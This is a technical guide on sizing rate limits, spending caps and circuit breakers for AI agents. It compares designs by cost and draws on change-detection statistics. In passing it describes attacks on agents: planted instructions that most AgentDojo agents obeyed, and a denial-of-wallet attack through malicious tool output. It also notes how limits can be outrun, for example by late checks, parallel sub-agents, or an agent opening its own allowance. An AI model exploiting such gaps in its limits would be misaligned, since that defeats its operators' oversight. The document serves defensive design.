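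Raising the bucket's capacity doesn't add permits to it. If the software changes b from 200 to 1,800 when the billing job begins, the bucket still holds only 200 permits, and the job trips the cap after twenty minutes, as if there were no allowance. The software has to add the extra 1,600 permits at the start, or raise the capacity more than six hours earlier so the refill can supply them.

When the allowance ends, the software should reset the bucket to 200 permits. Otherwise, if the billing job was smaller than expected or never ran, as many as 1,800 permits could remain for a runaway to use later. Without the reset, a full-sized billing job would also leave the bucket empty, and the next small cluster of ordinary updates could cause a false trip.

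The allowance also has to be open when the job actually runs. If the job starts an hour late and the allowance keeps its original hours, the last 900 updates fall under the ordinary bucket. The agent reaches its limit after 300 of them and leaves 600 unfinished. The simplest fix is to let the job's scheduler open the allowance when the job starts, within a longer announced period, and close it three hours later. The scheduler has to be outside the agent, since otherwise a malfunctioning agent could open its own allowance.

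An allowance can also be limited to one job. In the scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent can spend a top-up only on the access that the owner approved, in the same task, and the top-up expires when that access does. In design C, the billing job would get its own bucket of 1,800 permits, while the agent's other work stayed under the bucket of 200. A fault in the agent's ordinary work would trip the cap as quickly at month-end as on any other day, but the separate bucket would not help if the billing job itself malfunctioned.

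Mohammadi similarly records approved exceptions in a separate account instead of raising the normal budget, so the normal limit is unchanged after an exception ends. In the simulation, after a burst had used up the budget, a limited number of exceptions restored normal work to 93% of its usual level and added $75,000 of exposure.

### Limits over several time scales

Several limits can work together to catch different kinds of runaway behavior. *Rate Limiting Patterns*, by Redis creator antirez, describes combining limits of 10 requests a second, 100 a minute and 1,000 an hour. The software rejects a request that breaks any of them. A limit over a longer period has an effect only if it is lower than what the shorter limits would allow over that period. For example, 100 requests a minute would allow 6,000 an hour, so the hourly limit has to be below 6,000.

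Designs A and B work better together than separately. The billing job stays within both buckets' limits. The fast runaway empties B's bucket after about 126 updates, and the slow runaway, which B would never stop, empties A's after 2,700. Combining B with C limits the slow runaway to 300 updates outside month-end. It also stops the fast one after about 126, even during the month-end hours. Engineers have long limited internet traffic in a similar way, and Jiang notes that one standard description combines a token bucket with a maximum rate.

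Stopping slower runaways requires a limit over a longer period. Under A, C or D, an agent can make just under 300 wrong updates an hour, or about 7,200 a day, without ever emptying the bucket. Under B, it can make nearly 24,000 a day. A daily cap would limit the total to 2,000 under all four designs. Under B, the cap stops the slow runaway after at most 2 hours and 13 minutes, and sooner if the agent has already done ordinary work that day.

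The agent makes about 960 updates on an ordinary day (40 an hour for 24 hours), and the daily cap is about twice that. On a month-end day it makes about 3,540 (2,700 from the billing job and 840 in the other 21 hours). The daily cap therefore needs its own scheduled allowance for those days, perhaps 4,000, or it will stop the billing job even though the hourly bucket allows it.

With a sliding 24-hour count, this allowance has to last longer than the job. The job's updates stay in the count for a day, so the total doesn't fall below 2,000 until about 23 hours after the job ends. A cap that returned to 2,000 when the job finished would trip on the next ordinary update. A count by calendar day avoids this if the job finishes before midnight, but like any fixed window, it allows a runaway agent that starts late in the evening to use two days' allowances within a few hours.

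Mohammadi writes that "short windows bound bursts, longer windows bound campaigns". In one of the simulations, a deliberate campaign spread its purchases over three budget periods, and 72% of it got through because the budget reset each time. The daily cap also resets, so it can miss errors made at a slower rate. An agent that makes 80 wrong updates an hour makes only 1,920 in a day, so it will never reach a cap of 2,000 if it does nothing else. A weekly cap would catch it eventually, but someone checking a sample of the records would probably find the errors sooner.

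### When several agents share a limit

Burst allowances add up across agents. If ten agents each have design C's ordinary bucket, together they can make 2,000 updates at once and 3,000 an hour after that. A limit that looks cautious for one agent may therefore let the group put a heavy load on the company's database.

This worst case requires all the agents to be busy at once, which is unlikely if they work independently. Tabatabaee and colleagues calculated how much smaller a shared bucket can be when agents are independent. Suppose a hundred agents each make one call a minute, each at its own randomly chosen moment that stays the same every minute, and the shared bucket refills at 100 permits a minute. The bucket must hold 100 permits to cover the worst case, but by their formula about 23 are enough to be 99% sure that it never runs out.

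Agents often aren't independent, though, because the same event can set them all to work. In Mohammadi's simulation, each of fifty agents obeyed a $50,000 limit per purchase and a fixed rate limit, yet together they reached 2.4 times the company's tolerance on average. With a thousand agents, the figure was 48 times. Mohammadi also found that in runs from AgentDojo, a public test of how agents respond to malicious instructions, an average of 84% of agents that met the same planted instruction took the same external action. These results are a good reason to set a shared cap in addition to the individual ones, and not to reduce it on the assumption that the agents' errors are unrelated.

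An agent that starts sub-agents raises a similar problem. If each new sub-agent gets a full bucket, a runaway agent can get more permits by delegating. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already spent, so delegation doesn't create a new budget.

A burst allowance larger than the model provider accepts is of little use to legitimate work, because agents can fail when they hit the provider's limit. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) began *HIVEMIND* after three of their own eleven coding agents failed partway through a job, each having used about 45,000 tokens. In their tests with a simulated provider, five simultaneous agents all finished their work, but with ten or more, over 70% failed when they hit the provider's limit. A central queue that spaced out requests and retried failures reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 18%.

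### Stricter limits for irreversible actions

A token bucket that uses one permit for every action treats a changed address and a sent email alike. Mohammadi gives the example of a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract, which leave a company with very different losses. A limit strict enough for contracts would also stop ordinary drafting.

One solution is to make more dangerous actions use more permits. Mohammadi counts each purchase against the limit as the estimated loss after attempts to recover the money, set high enough to cover 95% of cases. With a mix of refundable and final purchases, this let the agents complete 1.8 times as much business as a limit based on the purchase price. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or permissions, although they apply these to the time an agent holds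 access, not to each action.

The charge is a guess, and it is safer to guess too high. When Mohammadi halved the correct charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs without any warning. When the charge was four times too high, the agents could complete only 5% of the proposed business, which is serious but quickly noticed.

Weighted permits don't work well for very rare actions, because the refill meant for common actions can also be used for the rare ones. If a customer email uses 50 permits, design C allows four emails at once from a full bucket. But its refill of 300 permits an hour also allows six emails every hour, or 144 a day, from an agent that normally sends two a day. A separate bucket for emails, with b = 3 and a refill of three a day, is better. The agent can send its usual two, and a runaway agent can send at most three at once and six in any 24 hours.

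Some actions are too harmful to allow even once by mistake. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent can disclose secret data in seconds, before any budget runs out. They recommend that a person approve each use of access that could cause irreversible harm, or that the company forbid such use.

### Microsoft's and GitHub's designs

The tutorial for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft, 2026) combines a token bucket with a lifetime cap on tool calls, as described earlier. A lifetime cap is a bucket that never refills (r = 0 in the formulas above), which suits a job of known size. A lifetime cap of 3,000 on the month-end billing job would let it finish and would limit a fault to 3,000 wrong updates, however slowly they came. A lifetime cap doesn't suit an agent that runs all year, because legitimate work would eventually use up the permits.

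The token bucket in the tutorial starts with three permits and adds one each second, which allows 3,600 updates an hour. It would first refuse the fast runaway after about 12 updates, in nine seconds. Since the sample code doesn't halt the agent, the runaway could then continue at 3,600 an hour. The slow runaway would never reach the limit. These values are for teaching and aren't recommendations, but they show that a limit can look strict per second and still allow thousands of updates an hour, so it helps to convert it into a daily total before approving it.

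Microsoft supplements these two limits with other controls. Its *Kill switch and rate limiting*, another chapter of the documentation, places token buckets both in the software that runs the agent and at the point where web requests enter. Separate circuit breakers trip when an agent's behaviour looks abnormal. If they detect the behaviour, these breakers could in principle stop a runaway agent that acts slowly enough to stay within its permits.

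GitHub's Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on tasks in a code repository. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent has no permission to write to the repository directly. It requests changes, which separate jobs check and carry out, with a limit for each type of operation. The agent can therefore read a lot of code in a burst without being able to post a lot of comments.

The strictest limits apply to operations that start more work. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, a run can by default assign one task to another agent, assign one to a bot and start one further workflow. If each agent could start three more, the fifth generation would contain 243 agents. With a limit of one, each generation contains only one agent, although the chain can still continue indefinitely.

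GitHub also enforces a ten-second delay between agent assignments and a five-second delay between workflow starts, and users can't turn either off. A fixed delay is a throttle with almost no burst allowance. However high a user raises the default limits, one queue can't make more than about 360 assignments an hour, or 720 workflow starts. A fixed delay suits operations that should be rare, but it would work badly for the customer-records agent. The delay could be at most four seconds if the billing job is to finish in three hours, and that would slow the fast runaway from 4,800 updates an hour to 900 without stopping it.

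Adding a time limit would stop a runaway agent. The agent's part of a GitHub workflow ends after 20 minutes by default. In that time the slow runaway would make 300 updates, the same as under design C, and the fast one would make 1,600. The limit would also stop the month-end job with 2,400 updates left, so a company would have to extend the limit for that job or split the work into nine runs.

Users can also limit how often one person may start a workflow, for example to five runs an hour. By default, this limit exempts everyone with an admin, maintain or write role, so it won't stop a faulty script that uses a maintainer's account. GitHub's *Automated Repository Maintenance* advises matching the rate of automated work to the time people have to review it. For work that people check, review time is a better basis for choosing r than the agent's past activity, since a limit based on past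 activity may allow far more than anyone can read.

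## Weighing false trips against missed runaways

Designs A to D differ in how often they stop legitimate work and in how much a runaway can do before it stops. To compare them, a company can convert both kinds of error into money:

Expected yearly cost = (false trips × cost of each) + (runaways × actions each takes before it stops × cost per wrong action)

Runaways that the cap catches also add to this cost, because each one acts for a while before it trips.

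### What belongs in each cost

After a false trip, people have to spend time finding out what happened and resetting the agent. Half-finished work can be a bigger problem. In *The Cost Circuit Breaker*, Chedal describes nine agents that his small firm runs for writing, analysis and administration. His examples of interrupted work are an article half-written to a website, a partly saved data analysis and a series of social media posts cut off in the middle. He says restarting from such a state is often harder than letting the job finish.

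Halting the customer-records agent 20 minutes into the month-end job leaves 2,400 records out of date. If invoices go out that night, the company bills some customers on their new terms and others on their old ones. Halting the agent on a quiet Tuesday might take up an hour of somebody's time.

The cost per wrong action includes the charge for the call, the work of finding and repairing the damage, and any harm done before the repair. If a wrong update costs $2 to correct, as assumed earlier, and causes another $3 of harm on average, it costs $5 in total.

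Multiplying by the number of actions is accurate only if the thousandth wrong update does as much harm as the first. If the company can restore the whole database from a backup for a fixed price, the later errors add little harm.

Harm that nobody can undo can greatly raise the average cost of a wrong update, even when it is rare. Suppose one wrong update in a thousand closes a customer's account and loses the company $10,000 of business. That raises the average cost by $10, from $5 to $15. An average isn't suitable for weighing harm that the company couldn't survive.

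### The four designs in dollars

Suppose the customer-records agent has one fast runaway (4,800 updates an hour) and one slow runaway (900 an hour) each year. A false trip costs $400 and a wrong update costs $5. Designs A and B each trip falsely once a year, on an unexpectedly large job. Design C trips falsely six times, and design D eighteen times, because it also stops all twelve month-end jobs. Design B never stops the slow runaway, which continues for 12 hours until a person notices it.

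| Design | False trips a year | Their cost | Wrong updates a year | Their cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $400 | 4,620 | $23,100 | about $23,500 |
| B | 1 | $400 | 10,926 | $54,630 | about $55,000 |
| C | 6 | $2,400 | about 530 | $2,650 | about $5,050 |
| D | 18 | $7,200 | 513 | $2,565 | about $9,800 |

Design C is the cheapest, although it stops legitimate work six times as often as design A. Its five extra false trips cost $2,000, but it prevents about $20,000 more damage than A.

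Design B's total depends almost entirely on how quickly somebody notices the slow runaway. If that takes five hours, B's total is about the same as A's. For B to match C, somebody would have to notice it within 54 minutes, day or night.

Design D's total is probably too low. It includes only one false trip per month-end, which assumes that whoever resets the agent also lifts the cap for the rest of the job. If they only refill the bucket, the agent trips again every 300 updates, or eight times per job, and D costs about $43,000 a year. A halt at month-end may also cost more than $400. If each one costs more than about $1,540, D is more expensive than A even with one trip per job.

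The ranking also depends on the cost of a wrong action. Below about $0.49 per wrong update, A is cheaper than C, because the damage it allows costs less than five extra false trips. An agent that only looks things up, at a fraction of a cent per call, should therefore have a high cap.

Running B's bucket alongside C's would save about $470 a year by stopping the fast runaway sooner. One false trip from the added bucket would cancel most of a year's savings.

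The number of runaways is the least certain figure in the calculation. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases from 21 software projects in which agents overran their budgets between 2023 and 2026. These cases show that overruns recur, but not how often an agent has one, because the catalogue includes only overruns. The choice between A and C doesn't require a precise rate, though. At $5 per wrong update, C is cheaper as long as the agent has at least one fast and one slow runaway every ten years.

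### If runaways start when the agent is busiest

These totals are based on runaways happening at random times. Design C's scheduled allowance is open for 36 hours a year, or 0.4% of the time, so a random runaway will rarely coincide with it. The risk of that overlap adds only about $85 to C's yearly cost.

Runaways may be more likely during legitimate bursts, though. A month-end job touches records that nothing else has touched for weeks, puts more load on the database and causes more timeouts, any of which can start a faulty loop. Chedal describes a morning when a failed connection led one agent to retry an expensive job three times, just as three legitimate jobs of the same kind started.

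C's yearly cost is about $4,965 + $20,535 × p, where p is the share of runaways that begin during the month-end hours. If p is 10%, C costs about $7,000. D becomes cheaper than C when p exceeds about 23%, because D never opens a larger bucket. C stays cheaper than A until p reaches about 90%.

A company can check this assumption by recording when each fault began and which job the agent was doing. Even one or two faults during the 36 month-end hours would be good evidence that runaways don't start at random times, since random ones would almost never fall there. Knowing the job also shows whether a separate bucket for the billing work would help.

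### Why most trips turn out to be false

With a cap at the 99th percentile, 220 updates in an hour, legitimate work will trip it in about 88 hours a year. If there are also two runaways that year and the cap catches both, they will account for only 2 of the 90 trips, or about 2%.

Counting each month-end job as one trip instead of three reduces the false trips to about 64 but raises the share of trips that are real to only 3%. This cap would still cost about $27,800 a year, more than design A, with nearly all of that coming from false trips.

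The problem is the base rate, meaning how common runaways are to begin with. When almost every hour is normal, even a small error rate in normal hours produces more trips than the runaways do. Gonçalves, Menasché and colleagues (2020), in *A Model-Based Approach to Anomaly Detection*, give a simple formula for the chance that a false alarm comes before the next real fault:

1 / (1 + A × α)

Here A is the average time to a false alarm and α is the number of faults per unit of time. Under design C, A is a sixth of a year and α is two faults a year, so the chance that a trip is false is 75%. A direct count gives the same result, since six of C's eight trips a year are false.

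The formula also shows why published accuracy figures may not carry over to a working agent. Gonçalves and colleagues tested their detector on a simulated brokerage system with faults they injected themselves, and 90% to 98% of its alarms were correct. If the same detector ran on a system with two faults a year, a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

By this measure, design A is the most accurate of the four, because two of its three trips are real, compared with two of twenty for D. But A is accurate because it waits until the evidence is overwhelming, and by then the slow runaway has made 2,700 wrong updates. The company should therefore choose the cap with the lowest total cost, not the most accurate one. A low share of real trips still matters, because people who see mostly false trips tend to loosen the cap, and the yearly cost formula leaves that out.

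### The token bucket as a change detector

Statisticians were studying this trade-off long before AI agents existed. In 1954 E. S. Page published a method for noticing when a factory process has drifted from its normal level. The method, now called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), does the same calculation as a token bucket.

Let L be the number of permits missing from the bucket, much like the tally that gave the smallest burst allowance, and let x be the number of actions in the latest hour:

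L = max(0, previous L + x − r)

The agent trips when L exceeds b. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the CUSUM rule in nearly the same form. The rule subtracts the normal mean plus an allowance (r here) from each value, adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold (b here).

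The earlier tally applies the floor at zero before adding each new action, whereas CUSUM applies it afterward. The earlier tally is therefore always exactly one higher, which makes no practical difference. The limiter in *ALBUS* (2023), which describes a detector for bursts of network traffic, uses the same order as the earlier tally.

In normal work, x averages less than r, so the tally keeps falling back towards zero. After a fault, x exceeds r and the tally climbs. In an example from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the data change at observation 200 and the tally crosses the threshold at observation 212.

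#### Time to a false alarm and delay in detection

The theory measures a detector by its average time to a false alarm and its average delay after a real change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 result that no other method can achieve a substantially shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM as the required time between false alarms becomes very long. The result assumes that whoever sets up the detector knows how the data behave before and after the change.

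*Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) uses a threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired time to a false alarm, and the detection delay grows in proportion to the threshold. Doubling the threshold therefore doubles the delay but squares the time to a false alarm. In the ideal case, going from an average of one false alarm in 100 hours to one in 10,000 hours only doubles the delay.

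For these guarantees, the tally has to add the logarithm of how much likelier each count is during a fault than in normal work. A token bucket does this, up to a constant factor, if actions arrive independently at a steady rate u, a runaway raises that rate to v, and the refill rate is

r = (v − u) / ln(v / u)

With u = 40, this gives a refill rate of about 276 when v = 900 and about 994 when v = 4,800. These are close to the 300 used in designs A, C and D and the 1,000 used in design B. Because the two rates are so far apart, one refill rate can't suit both runaways.

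Under the same assumptions, the bucket would need to hold only about three permits to limit false alarms to about one a year. A real agent's actions come in clusters, so it would constantly empty a bucket that small. The bucket's size therefore has to come from the agent's log or from a realistic model of its busy hours.

Textbook settings can also fail on such data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* reports that people often set the allowance to half a standard deviation and the threshold to four. For the customer-records agent, with a mean of about 50 and a standard deviation of about 38, that means r = 69 and b = 152. Any single hour above 221 updates would trip the cap. That limit is almost the same as the 99th-percentile cap, which normal work exceeds in 88 hours a year. Several moderately busy hours in a row would also trip it.

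#### What another hundred permits costs

The table compares bucket sizes at a refill rate of 300, outside the month-end hours. It uses the log-normal curve from the baseline and assumes each hour's updates arrive evenly. It leaves out large unannounced jobs, which would account for most of the six false trips assumed for design C.

| Burst allowance (b) | False trips a year from busy hours | Their cost | Wrong updates by the two runaways | Their cost | Total |
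|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9 | $2,370 | 128 | $640 | $3,010 |
| 100 | 2.9 | $1,170 | 257 | $1,280 | $2,450 |
| 200 | 0.8 | $330 | 513 | $2,570 | $2,900 |
| 300 | 0.3 | $110 | 770 | $3,850 | $3,960 |

Of these buckets, the one with 100 permits costs the least, but only slightly less than the one with 200. Updates that cluster within an hour would trip the smaller bucket more often than the table shows, so design C's 200-permit bucket is a reasonable choice.

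Each extra permit adds about $13 a year to the expected damage, so another hundred cost about $1,280 a year. At $400 per false trip, they are worth having only if they prevent more than three false trips a year. In this table, going from 200 to 300 permits prevents about one every two years, although a few unannounced jobs that would trip a limit of 200 but not 300 could make the increase worthwhile.

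Gonçalves and colleagues choose their detector's bucket sizes in a similar way. They minimise the detection delay plus a weight times the chance of a false alarm, or pick the smallest bucket that keeps false alarms below a target. Their formula counts the delay in measurements, not in dollars, so the operator has to choose the weight.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM alarm for multi-agent systems. The alarm adjusts its threshold to approach a false-alarm rate that the designer chooses, and the detection delay again grows at most in proportion to the threshold. Choosing a false-alarm rate is simpler than estimating the harm from false trips and missed runaways, but a rate that suits an agent reading files could be far too low for one sending payments.

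### Stopping an agent when it expects to fail

A cap could reduce both false trips and missed runaways if it used better evidence than the number of actions. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can tell that its own job will fail.

The researchers first let five models work without a budget on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, searches for answers in documents, real software repairs and a simulated warehouse business. They then replayed each run up to each turn and asked the same model how much more budget it needed, or whether finishing within the budget was impossible. Finally, they calculated what would have happened if software had stopped each run the first time the model answered "impossible".

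| Model | False-abort rate | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.6% | 64% | 124 of 215 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 56% | 123 of 221 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 50% | 101 of 183 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.9% | 39% | 140 of 306 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.2% | 28% | 62 of 169 |

The false-abort rate is the share of moments in successful runs at which the model wrongly answered "impossible", not the share of successful runs that were stopped. A long run gives the model many chances to make this mistake. Early stopping reduced the share of all runs that succeeded by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

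Misses were much more common, with between 42% and 63% of failed runs continuing to the end. Even after a failing run had used 60% of its budget, the models still rated it feasible more than 70% of the time, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping still saved a lot of tokens because a single "impossible" rating ended a run. Most of the savings came from the warehouse and software tasks, since the short document searches had almost no tokens left to save.

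Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished job. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail, and early stopping saves half their tokens but also ends three runs that would have succeeded. That saves the token cost of 20 runs. If the company can't rerun the three lost jobs, early stopping is worthwhile only when a finished job is worth less than about seven times the cost of a run, and many business tasks are worth more than that.

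Base rates make the method less promising for runaways. Failure was common in these tests, and Lin and colleagues made half the warehouse cases impossible so that they could measure both kinds of error. They say this doesn't represent real use. If one job in a thousand runs away and a single check wrongly stops 2.2% of good jobs, there will be about 22 false stops for every runaway.

Gemini saved twice as many tokens as Claude Opus with nearly the same false-abort rate, so judging feasibility more accurately can reduce missed runaways without stopping much more good work, while changing b can only trade one error for the other. But here the agent judges its own task, and all five models underestimated the budget they still needed. A company could use an answer of "impossible" as an additional reason to stop, but shouldn't let "feasible" override the cap.

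### Three presets and the work they stop

Security researchers have tested ready-made limits on agents that an attacker is trying to keep busy. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a denial-of-wallet attack, which aims to run up the victim's bill. A malicious tool returns long, plausible text that stays in the agent's history, so the victim pays to process it again at every later step.

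Their defence combines four limits, with strict, moderate and relaxed presets. The main settings are:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in a session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth of the input from one turn to the next, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Consecutive turns that use tools | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Total tool calls | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending in a session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

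All three presets stopped all 41 recorded attacks. Someone who looked only at this result might pick the strict preset to be safe, but the attacks give no reason to prefer it. The choice has to depend on what each preset does to legitimate work, and Zhang and colleagues measured that only for the moderate limits:

- The growth check stopped 2 of 1,050 ordinary tasks, most of them short.
- The limit on consecutive tool turns stopped all 60 of the longer workflows, which had 8 to 12 steps, at the sixth turn.
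- A fixed spending cap of $0.10, tested alone, stopped 9 of 24 workflows before they finished.

These results partly show what the other presets would have done. The strict preset allows three consecutive tool turns, so it would also have stopped all 60 longer workflows. The relaxed preset allows ten, so it would have let the shorter ones through. All 24 workflows ran without interruption under a different policy that never allowed more than $0.16, so the relaxed preset's $0.50 spending cap would not have stopped any of them.

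That other policy started at $0.10 and released more money only after software outside the agent verified that the work was progressing. Under it, 22 of 24 workflows succeeded, compared with 13 under the fixed cap. The average cost per session rose from $0.099 to $0.113, so the nine additional successes added about 32 cents in total. The test used one model, and the fixed cap did better when it ran second, probably because the provider charged less for text it had already processed. The exact gap between the two policies is therefore uncertain.

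Zhang and colleagues made a similar change to the limit on consecutive turns, applying it only when the agent's history was also growing abnormally. The limit then stopped none of the 60 workflows, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 attacks. The spending cap still interrupted seven of the workflows.

Looser limits also make financial sense here. Without any defence, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, although the experiment limited the number of turns. If a finished workflow is worth even a few dollars, a preset that stops every long one will soon cost more than the attacks. This comparison wouldn't apply to tools that can move money or delete files, because an attacker could do much more than run up a bill.

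### Is a false trip always better than a miss?

PolicyLayer, which sells limits for AI agents, advises customers in *What is a Circuit Breaker for AI Agents?* to start with sensitive ones, because false positives "are better than false negatives". Chedal, whose firm sells agent management, argues instead that stopping every agent by mistake is often worse than letting a person spend five minutes deciding what to pause, so his system only sends alerts.

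PolicyLayer is right about the customer-records agent if we compare a single missed runaway with a single false trip. A slow runaway that goes unnoticed for 12 hours costs $54,000, as much as 135 false trips. Even the 99th-percentile cap, with its 88 false trips, is better than no cap.

The comparison reverses when actions are cheap. If each wrong action costs one cent, the fast runaway costs $48 an hour and would have to run for more than eight hours to cost as much as one false trip. The slow runaway would have to run for about 44 hours. Chedal's agents, which normally cost $15 to $20 a day in total, are closer to this case. He estimates that his worst realistic runaway would cost $100 to $250.

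His approach still depends on somebody reading the alert. He notes that nobody watches the agents around the clock, so a fault at 2 a.m. on a Saturday could run for 14 hours before anyone checks. If spending rose as it did on the bad morning he describes, by about $16 every half hour, the fault would add about $450, which is unpleasant but tolerable for his firm.

Chedal makes an exception for agents that handle payments, change databases or alter infrastructure, and recommends stopping those automatically. That exception would cover the customer-records agent. PolicyLayer's false trips may cost less than $400, because its limiter blocks calls only until the rate falls, without requiring a person to step in, but a runaway can then start again. The two positions suit agents whose errors have very different costs, so they conflict less than they seem to.

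The choice between two working caps depends on how much damage the tighter one prevents for each false trip it adds, and neither maxim helps with that. At $400 per false trip and $5 per wrong update, a tighter cap has to prevent at least 80 wrong updates per added false trip to break even. Moving from design A to C prevents about 820 per added false trip. Moving from C to D prevents between one and two, and moving from C to the 99th-percentile cap prevents about one.

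## Testing the cap and deciding what happens when it trips

On paper, design C was the cheapest of the four, with 200 permits, a refill of 300 an hour and a larger allowance at month-end. Before relying on it, the company can test it in four stages: replay old logs through the limiter, run the limiter in shadow mode through a known peak, set off a harmless runaway, and then enforce the cap for a few agents. The company also has to decide what happens when an agent reaches the limit, because the last two stages test that response as well as the limit itself.

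### Replaying old logs

A replay runs the timestamp of every past action through the limiter and records when it would have tripped. Using the limiter's own code is better than using a spreadsheet copy because the replay can then also catch mistakes such as a refill rate entered per minute instead of per hour, or a month-end allowance that opens in the wrong time zone.

The replay should use months that weren't used to choose the cap, because the smallest bucket that passes a log will always pass that same log again. With a year of data, the company could choose the cap from nine months and replay the other three.

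If design D's bucket of 200 keeps refusing actions during the month-end job, it refuses 1,600 of the 2,700 updates. These refusals count as one false trip, because in practice the agent would have halted at the first one.

Replaying old logs against the cap can't show what the agent would have done after the cap refused an action. It might have waited, retried at once or tried another tool. Old logs also contain few runaways, so a replay mostly measures how often the cap would trip during normal work.

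The closest published guide to this kind of test is Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025). It covers web services, where a circuit breaker stops sending requests to another service once too many of them fail. Engineers divide the log of a peak period into 30-second windows and plot the failure rate against the number of requests. The breaker can't trip until it has seen a minimum number of requests, which they set at the point where the failure rate becomes steady, because with fewer requests a few chance failures could trip it. Microsoft suggests tripping at a failure rate of 50% or more.

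A breaker like this could have stopped the accounting agent, whose corrections kept failing. It wouldn't stop a runaway whose wrong updates all succeed.

Microsoft also checks coverage, the share of windows with enough requests for the breaker to work, and recommends more than 50%. If a breaker for the customer-records agent needed ten calls in five minutes, it would cover only about 7% of ordinary hours. Low coverage matters less for runaways than for failing web services, because even the slow runaway makes 75 calls in five minutes, well above the minimum.

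### Shadow mode through a month-end

Shadow mode tests the limiter on current work, with the current model and the live counting software. *Uber's Rate Limiting System* (Jiang, Gutal and Sheth, 2026) describes how Uber uses it for requests between its own services. Before enforcing a limit, teams can watch dashboards of the requests it would have dropped. The article doesn't report how many bad limits this caught.

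The trial of design C has to include a month-end, because C and D behave the same way in nearly all other hours. The log should record the lowest number of permits left as well as any trips. C's month-end bucket is only just large enough for the billing job, so a count close to zero would be a warning that next month's job may not fit.

A month in shadow mode without a false trip is weak evidence that the cap will rarely trip during ordinary hours. If false trips come at random, such a month is still consistent with as many as 36 a year. A month in shadow mode also gives almost no evidence about missed runaways, because runaways are even rarer. If there are two a year, the chance of seeing one in a given month is about 15%.

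A shadow cap stops nothing, so it can't show how the agent reacts to a halt. The company should keep a looser cap in force during the trial so that the agent still has a limit.

### A harmless runaway

To test whether the limiter stops an agent, the company can run a script under the agent's identity against a copy of the customer database. Runs at 4,800 and 900 pointless updates an hour should trip design C after about 213 and 300 updates, as calculated earlier. A third run at 310 an hour, just above the refill rate, would take 20 hours and 6,200 updates to empty the bucket, so the daily cap of 2,000 should stop it first, after about six and a half hours.

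Several things can go wrong that the arithmetic leaves out:

- The alert may go to someone who is asleep or has left the company.
- Sub-agents may keep working after their parent halts.
- Calls that the agent has already sent may still take effect.
- The agent may be able to reach the database through a second tool that the limiter doesn't count.

A script doesn't react to being refused, so the company should repeat the test with the real agent in a test environment. It could give the agent a record with a null value and a formatting tool that always fails, as in the accounting case.

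This test covers only faults somebody has thought of. An agent that passes it could still make varied, plausible but wrong updates at a normal pace.

### Limits that react one call too late

*Token Budgets* simulated a runaway of this kind, based on a retry loop from its catalogue of 63 budget overruns. What a company can learn from the catalogue also depends on how it was compiled.

Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, chose 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a cost overrun reported in their public issue trackers. He searched those trackers for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. He counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user described an overrun. The other 47 are feature requests, borderline cases and gaps that developers acknowledged.

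A second person labelled the reports without seeing Khan's labels, and the two agreed on 89% of them. Their labels separated fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, developers' comments and feature requests. The figure of 63 depends on a slightly different grouping, so the agreement supports it only indirectly. The two labellers agreed much less about what caused each overrun.

The catalogue can't be used to work out how often overruns happen, because Khan searched for reports of them and nobody counted the runs that went well. It also leaves out closed-source products. Khan separately checked 20 popular projects chosen without the catalogue's search terms and found candidate reports in 12. That is a share of projects, not of runs, so a project with one bad run in a million counts the same as a project that fails every day.

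Khan gave the retry loop a cap of about half a cent and ran it under several existing controls. With models that write long answers, step limits let spending go as high as 1,395% of the cap. Spending limits did better, but they checked the total only after each call returned. They let through the call that pushed spending over the cap and refused the next one, so the overshoot was part or all of the first call's cost.

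Khan's own limiter estimates the most a call could cost, reserves that amount beforehand and refunds whatever the call doesn't use. In a test with a two-cent cap, it stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, while five other controls exceeded it every time. The runs were nearly identical, so this is closer to one clear demonstration than to 30 independent results. A simple counter using the same estimate did equally well when only one agent was running.

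Reserving money also has a drawback, because the default estimate was four to six times the real charge. With the half-cent cap, the estimate for a single call to one model was about six times the budget, so the limiter would not start.

If the limiter counts actions, a late check lets one extra action through. An extra address update hardly matters, but an extra payment may account for the whole loss.

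Parallel agents make the problem worse. In another of Khan's tests, three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units and each spent 23, for a total of 69. This happened in all 30 trials because all three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending. It stopped when the software let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve its share. A simulated runaway should therefore use as many sub-agents as the real job does.

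Central limiters can also be slow to react. Uber's takes two or three seconds, and Jiang and colleagues say this delay rarely matters except in a very short, very high burst. The fast runaway would make about four extra updates in that time. A script that sends 500 emails in one second would finish before the limiter reacted.

### A few agents first

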